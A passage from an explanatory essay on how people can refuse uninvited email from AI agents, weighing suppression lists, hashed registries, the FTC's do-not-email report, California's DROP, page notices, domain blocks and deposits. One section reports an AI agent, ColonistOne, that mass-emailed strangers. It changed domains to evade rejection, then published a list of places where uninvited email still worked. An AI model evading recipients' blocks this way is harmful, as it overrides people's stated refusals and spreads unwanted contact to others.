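She can extend her refusal to the operator in words or with a click. "No more emails from AI agents" refuses a whole class of senders, and an operator that receives it should block every uninvited approach from its users, except from people she already deals with and for serious warnings like the one about the child seat. Another company's agents should respect it too, if they know about it. A click, which iLands now allows, can also extend the refusal, provided that the page explains the difference between refusing one user's agent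 and refusing all of the operator's agents, because somebody who has just unsubscribed from one unwanted email may not realise that another 80 agents are still free to write.

A pattern of refusals can also affect agents acting for other users. The operator learns little when someone turns down one user's agent, but a good deal when she turns down five in a fortnight, even if each reply was only a polite "no thanks". It could then hold back further approaches from strangers and tell her once, in an acknowledgement it was already sending, how to allow them again. Five is an arbitrary threshold, but a rule like this needs one because each user sees only one refusal and has no reason to stop.

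An operator also shouldn't wait for refusals before it acts. A limit on the total number of first approaches a person can get from its users' agents would have protected Sebo, who refused nobody because he answered none of the emails. At one a week, all 81 agents would take more than a year and a half to reach him. Deciding which agent goes first would cause arguments, especially if the operator sold the places. Jay suggests a simpler restriction, that an agent should contact only people its owner would have contacted personally. No operator could check that reliably, but if users took it seriously, most of the 81 agents would never contact Sebo, so he wouldn't have to refuse them.

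## How could a refusal be passed between agents?

Suppose the flood researcher has told one operator, "No more emails from AI agents." Another company's agents should respect this if they know about it, but somebody has to tell them. Telling more senders about her refusal can prevent more unwanted email, but it also lets more strangers know that her address works and what she doesn't want to receive.

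The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of companies that hold the list. If each company has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its copy in a given year, a list held by one company will almost certainly stay private that year, but a list held by 650 has a 48% chance of leaking.

| Method | What it stores | Who can read it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's suppression list | Her address and what she refused | The operator | Other operators never see it |
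| Shared list of hashed addresses | Codes made from the addresses | Every sender with a copy | Senders can test guesses against it |
| Public registry | The addresses of everyone who signs up | The registry, and senders indirectly | Dishonest senders use it to find working addresses |
| Notice on her own page | Her own words | Anyone | Agents miss it or ignore it |
| Domain block | The sender's domain | Her mail system | It stops innocent senders, while others change domain |

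### A list inside one company

An operator-wide suppression list works like a single agent's record of refusals, except that the software checks it for every user. As with an objection under the GDPR, the operator has to keep the address of the person who refused so that nobody adds them to a contact list again by mistake.

California has recognised the same need in its privacy law. Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that from January 2027, a business that deletes someone's information may keep the minimum it needs to stop that information returning from another source.

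The agents don't need to read the list. The operator can tell an agent only that an address is "unavailable", and use that word for people who have refused, people who have already been contacted too many times, and addresses that don't work. The agent can then invite someone else without its user learning which reason applies. The operator should also limit how many addresses a user can try, because he could otherwise use the answers to work out who is on the list.

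### Why doesn't hashing keep a shared list secret?

Operators could hash the addresses on their lists before sharing them, so that the addresses aren't readable. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can, in practice, recover the text from the code. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), a report to the US Congress, gives the example of "abc@ftc.gov", which becomes a 40-character code beginning "5519e3".

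But a dishonest sender can guess the researcher's address, because many universities build email addresses from people's names. He can then hash the guess and look for the code in the list, without having to work backwards. A computer scientist advising the FTC noted that an ordinary desktop computer could hash millions of addresses in seconds. Even at one million a second, he could try a million names at each of a thousand universities in about 17 minutes.

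Salting, which means adding random characters to each address before hashing it, doesn't help much. Senders need those characters to check their own contacts, so dishonest senders get them too.

The list's owner could instead keep the extra characters secret and check addresses on request. Senders then couldn't test guesses on their own computers, and the owner could limit each sender's requests. But the answers would still show who was on the list. The head of an email industry group told the FTC that no technical method could avoid this, because you can't tell a sender whom to leave alone without identifying those people.

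### Why did the FTC reject a national registry?

Congress asked for the report because the national do-not-call registry had been successful. The FTC's staff interviewed more than 80 people and hired three computer scientists to assess the security of a similar registry for email. The FTC concluded that an email registry would fail to reduce spam and might increase it.

The FTC's main worry was that spammers would use the registry to find people. Phone numbers were easy to find in directories or by dialling in sequence, but no directory of working email addresses existed, and the registry would have created one. The FTC estimated that even at one cent per address, a list of 300 million would be worth $3 million. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell its 42 million subscribers not to sign up if the FTC gave marketers copies of the list.

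Keeping the list on a government computer wouldn't have solved this. Under one proposal, marketers would submit their mailing lists and get them back without the registered addresses. A spammer could compare the two versions and learn that every missing address worked. Another proposal was to plant secret addresses in the registry and watch for email to them, but a spammer who only checked addresses he already had would never come across the planted ones.

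The FTC also doubted that it could catch offenders. One large internet provider collected over 45 million spam messages in 2003 and linked 2.6 million of them to 271 senders. After about 12,100 hours of work, it had enough evidence to sue or warn only 91 of those senders. Telemarketers were much easier to trace through phone companies' billing records, and most wanted to obey the law.

These objections are weaker for a registry that only known agent operators could use. Companies such as iLands have names and reputations, so they resemble telemarketers more than anonymous spammers. They already send their users' email, which also makes another of the proposals more practical. Marketers would have given their messages to an approved forwarding service, which would have delivered only those addressed to unregistered people and never told the marketers which ones it dropped. The FTC accepted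 that this would protect the list but feared that routing the country's email through one service would create a fragile bottleneck. An agent operator could filter its own users' messages this way without rerouting anyone else's email.

The researcher also risks less than most people by registering her address, because her university already publishes it. Someone who gives their address only to friends would risk much more.

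### What does California's DROP show?

California now runs a related shared list, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). It lets a resident send one request to every registered data broker, a business that sells information about people it has no direct relationship with. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) opened DROP to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

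CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes how deletion requests are matched to brokers' records. A resident enters identifying details such as an email address and phone number, and DROP hashes them immediately. Each broker downloads the hashed requests, puts its own records into the same standard format, since even a stray space would produce a different hash, then hashes them and looks for matches. A broker that finds a match must delete the resident's information, except what the law lets it keep, and must also delete any it collects later. Brokers have 45 days to do this, which Fox Rothschild reports will fall to 30 in January 2027.

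If her details match several people, the broker may keep the records but must stop selling or sharing them. This is sensible because deleting the wrong person's record could harm that person, while no longer selling it probably wouldn't. An agent operator that can't tell which of two hydrologists refused could similarly stop uninvited emails to both without deleting either from its users' contacts.

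Early figures are encouraging. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports over 550,000 sign-ups by the beginning of October. At least one broker had deleted information about 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had deleted information about 70%. According to Tobin's *What the Count Counts* (2026), the agency was reporting over 600,000 users and an average of more than 200 deletions per user by 24 November.

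A single request seems to reach many brokers that people would never have contacted separately. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers had reported receiving no deletion requests. But brokers report the deletion figures themselves, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* says that under the proposed rules, auditors would test the accuracy of the matching and couldn't rely mainly on managers' assurances.

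Hashing doesn't remove the risk of guessing here either, because every broker must be able to produce the same codes. DROP therefore depends heavily on controlling who gets the list. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* explains that brokers need an approved account and must pay for access, on top of a $6,000 annual registration fee. A large agent operator could easily afford similar charges, but someone running an open-source agent on a laptop couldn't, and so couldn't check the list.

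DROP also asks brokers to delete information, rather than asking senders not to write. It may still reduce unwanted email by making addresses harder to buy. Mondaq's *California Data Broker Developments* reports a $36,400 penalty against SalesIntel, which sells business contacts' names, job titles and email addresses, for failing to register on time. But an agent could still find the researcher's address on her university's website.

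### A notice on the recipient's own page

The researcher could write beside her address, "No sales or recruitment emails from AI agents. Questions about my data are welcome." This needs no central database, and she can change it whenever she likes. It also lets her refuse some purposes and allow others, which a list of addresses can't do unless its owner defines categories.

An agent that gets someone's address from a conference programme or a purchased list may never see a refusal notice on that person's web page. Operators could solve part of this by making their agents check a recipient's page before a first email, and by agreeing on a format for notices that software can read reliably. People without a web page would still have nowhere to put a notice.

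US law already gives some force to a website's notice that it won't pass on addresses for others to email. John Levine, who co-wrote the one-click unsubscribe standard, has such a notice at the foot of *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on his blog, Internet and e-mail policy and practice. Under CAN-SPAM, someone who knowingly sends unlawful commercial email to addresses that software collected from a site with this kind of notice commits a further violation. The notice doesn't make an otherwise lawful email illegal, so it wouldn't stop an agent from politely inviting him to a conference.

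### Blocking everyone at one domain

A recipient can also refuse mail from every address at a sender's domain, the part after the "@". Her mail system needs to store only the domain, so she reveals nothing about herself to other senders.

Easton's *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach* describes such a block. The post's named author is ColonistOne, the agent that emailed thousands of journalists and researchers. ColonistOne had sent a story idea to the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*. By its account, a bot replied that no human would read the message because an AI had written it, and that the newsletter had blocked the whole domain.

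The block would also have stopped any person who used that domain. If the researcher blocked the shared domain of an agent platform, she would lose the hydrologist's email about an error in her data along with the sales offers. She couldn't sensibly block Gmail or a large university, because too many people she knows write from there.

Senders can also easily avoid blocks by changing domains. ColonistOne was already using a second domain because Gmail had rejected email from its first, and its post described the change as a way around a poor reputation.

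ColonistOne wrote that it had stopped its planned follow-ups after the bot's reply. But it then published advice for other agents, including a list of places where uninvited email still worked, with universities at the top. So it passed the refusal on, but in a form that could lead more agents to write to people like the flood researcher. A useful record of a refusal should identify who other agents should leave alone, without suggestions for new people to contact.

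### Who is the sender?

The owner of a shared list must be able to identify senders in order to limit their requests and exclude those that misuse the answers. Recipients must also be able to identify senders, because a user could otherwise evade each refusal by creating a new agent.

In 2004, the FTC wanted reliable email authentication before anyone built a do-not-email registry. Mail companies have since widely adopted standards that check whether a message came from the domain it names, but these standards don't identify the person behind it. When 80 agents write from one platform's domain, the recipient can't tell whether they are acting for 80 users or one.

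Kgomo proposes that an agent's first email carry a stamp that lets the recipient trace it to a human. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, describes a more technical version that extends existing website login systems so that an agent can present signed proof of who authorised it and what it may do. An operator could then recognise that the organiser's new agent acts for the same man the researcher refused last month.

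Such proof could force users to reveal their names to every stranger they contact. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler and colleagues, suggests avoiding this by having a trusted issuer give each person a credential that proves to a website that he is a real person without showing which one. He would have a different pseudonym on each website but keep the same one every time he used that site. A refusal list that used this system could block a user without knowing his name, and he couldn't easily return as someone else.

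A sender can provide either kind of proof and still be inconsiderate. ColonistOne says it was open about being an AI, yet it sent thousands of uninvited emails. If being open mainly gets agents blocked, users will have a reason to hide their agents' identities unless operators or the law require disclosure.

### Could senders leave a deposit instead?

Recipients could require a deposit before accepting a stranger's message, instead of sharing refusals. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes that the recipient set the amount and, after reading the message, either keep the money or return it. Once she knows the sender, she can let him write without a deposit.

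In their model, a sender writes whenever a message is worth more to him than it costs to send. If s is its value and c the cost, he writes when s > c. A deposit of b that he expects to lose raises the threshold to

s > c + b

If he expects recipients to keep the deposit only a fraction k of the time, the threshold is c + kb. If an agent sells $20 portraits and one recipient in 500 buys one, each email brings in four cents on average. With a $2 deposit, the agent loses money if more than 2% of recipients keep it, even if the portraits and emails cost nothing to produce. A conference organiser who writes to one carefully chosen speaker risks only $2 and will probably get it back.

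This has an advantage over a tax on email, which would charge the organiser as much as the portrait seller. It also uses what senders know about their own messages, and recipients don't have to publish a list of refusals. But Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients could set deposits too high, or pretend to be interested in something to attract deposits they meant to keep.

The charge would often price out the people with the least money. Levine objects that $2 could be a large part of a week's spare income for someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who may not have a bank account to pay from. He was also corresponding with a student in Iraq who used a school's computers. A software company hoping for a $50,000 sale would barely notice $2.

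A deposit could also deter people who write mainly for the recipient's benefit. The hydrologist gains little by telling the researcher about an error in her data, so he may not bother if she might keep his $2. Loder and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that recipients could build a reputation for returning deposits, but that would reassure only strangers who knew about it.

Fraud is another difficulty. In *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, Lim (2008) argues that hijacked computers could make the system unworkable. Levine adds that deposits need good authentication to send money to the right people, and that anyone with good authentication could fight spam more directly.

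Even a working system should apply only to people who haven't refused. If the researcher has written "please don't write again", the organiser shouldn't be able to buy another attempt for $2.

### How much should a shared refusal reveal?

An operator that stores the researcher's exact words shouldn't send them to other companies. "I'm swamped until my grant goes in" would reveal that she is applying for funding, and another person's reply might mention an illness or a divorce. Other operators need only her address, in an agreed protected form, and the kind of approach she refused.

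Even a list of refusals can reveal too much. Suppose researchers could register a refusal of all job offers. If everyone in a department but one person did so, a manager who could see the list could guess that this person was looking for another job.

The operator should tell the person who will see her refusal, and share it with other companies only if she asks. For some people, the safer choice is to share nothing. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may badly want every agent to leave her alone, but if she puts her new address on a widely shared list, he could use an agent to check guesses against the list until he finds it.
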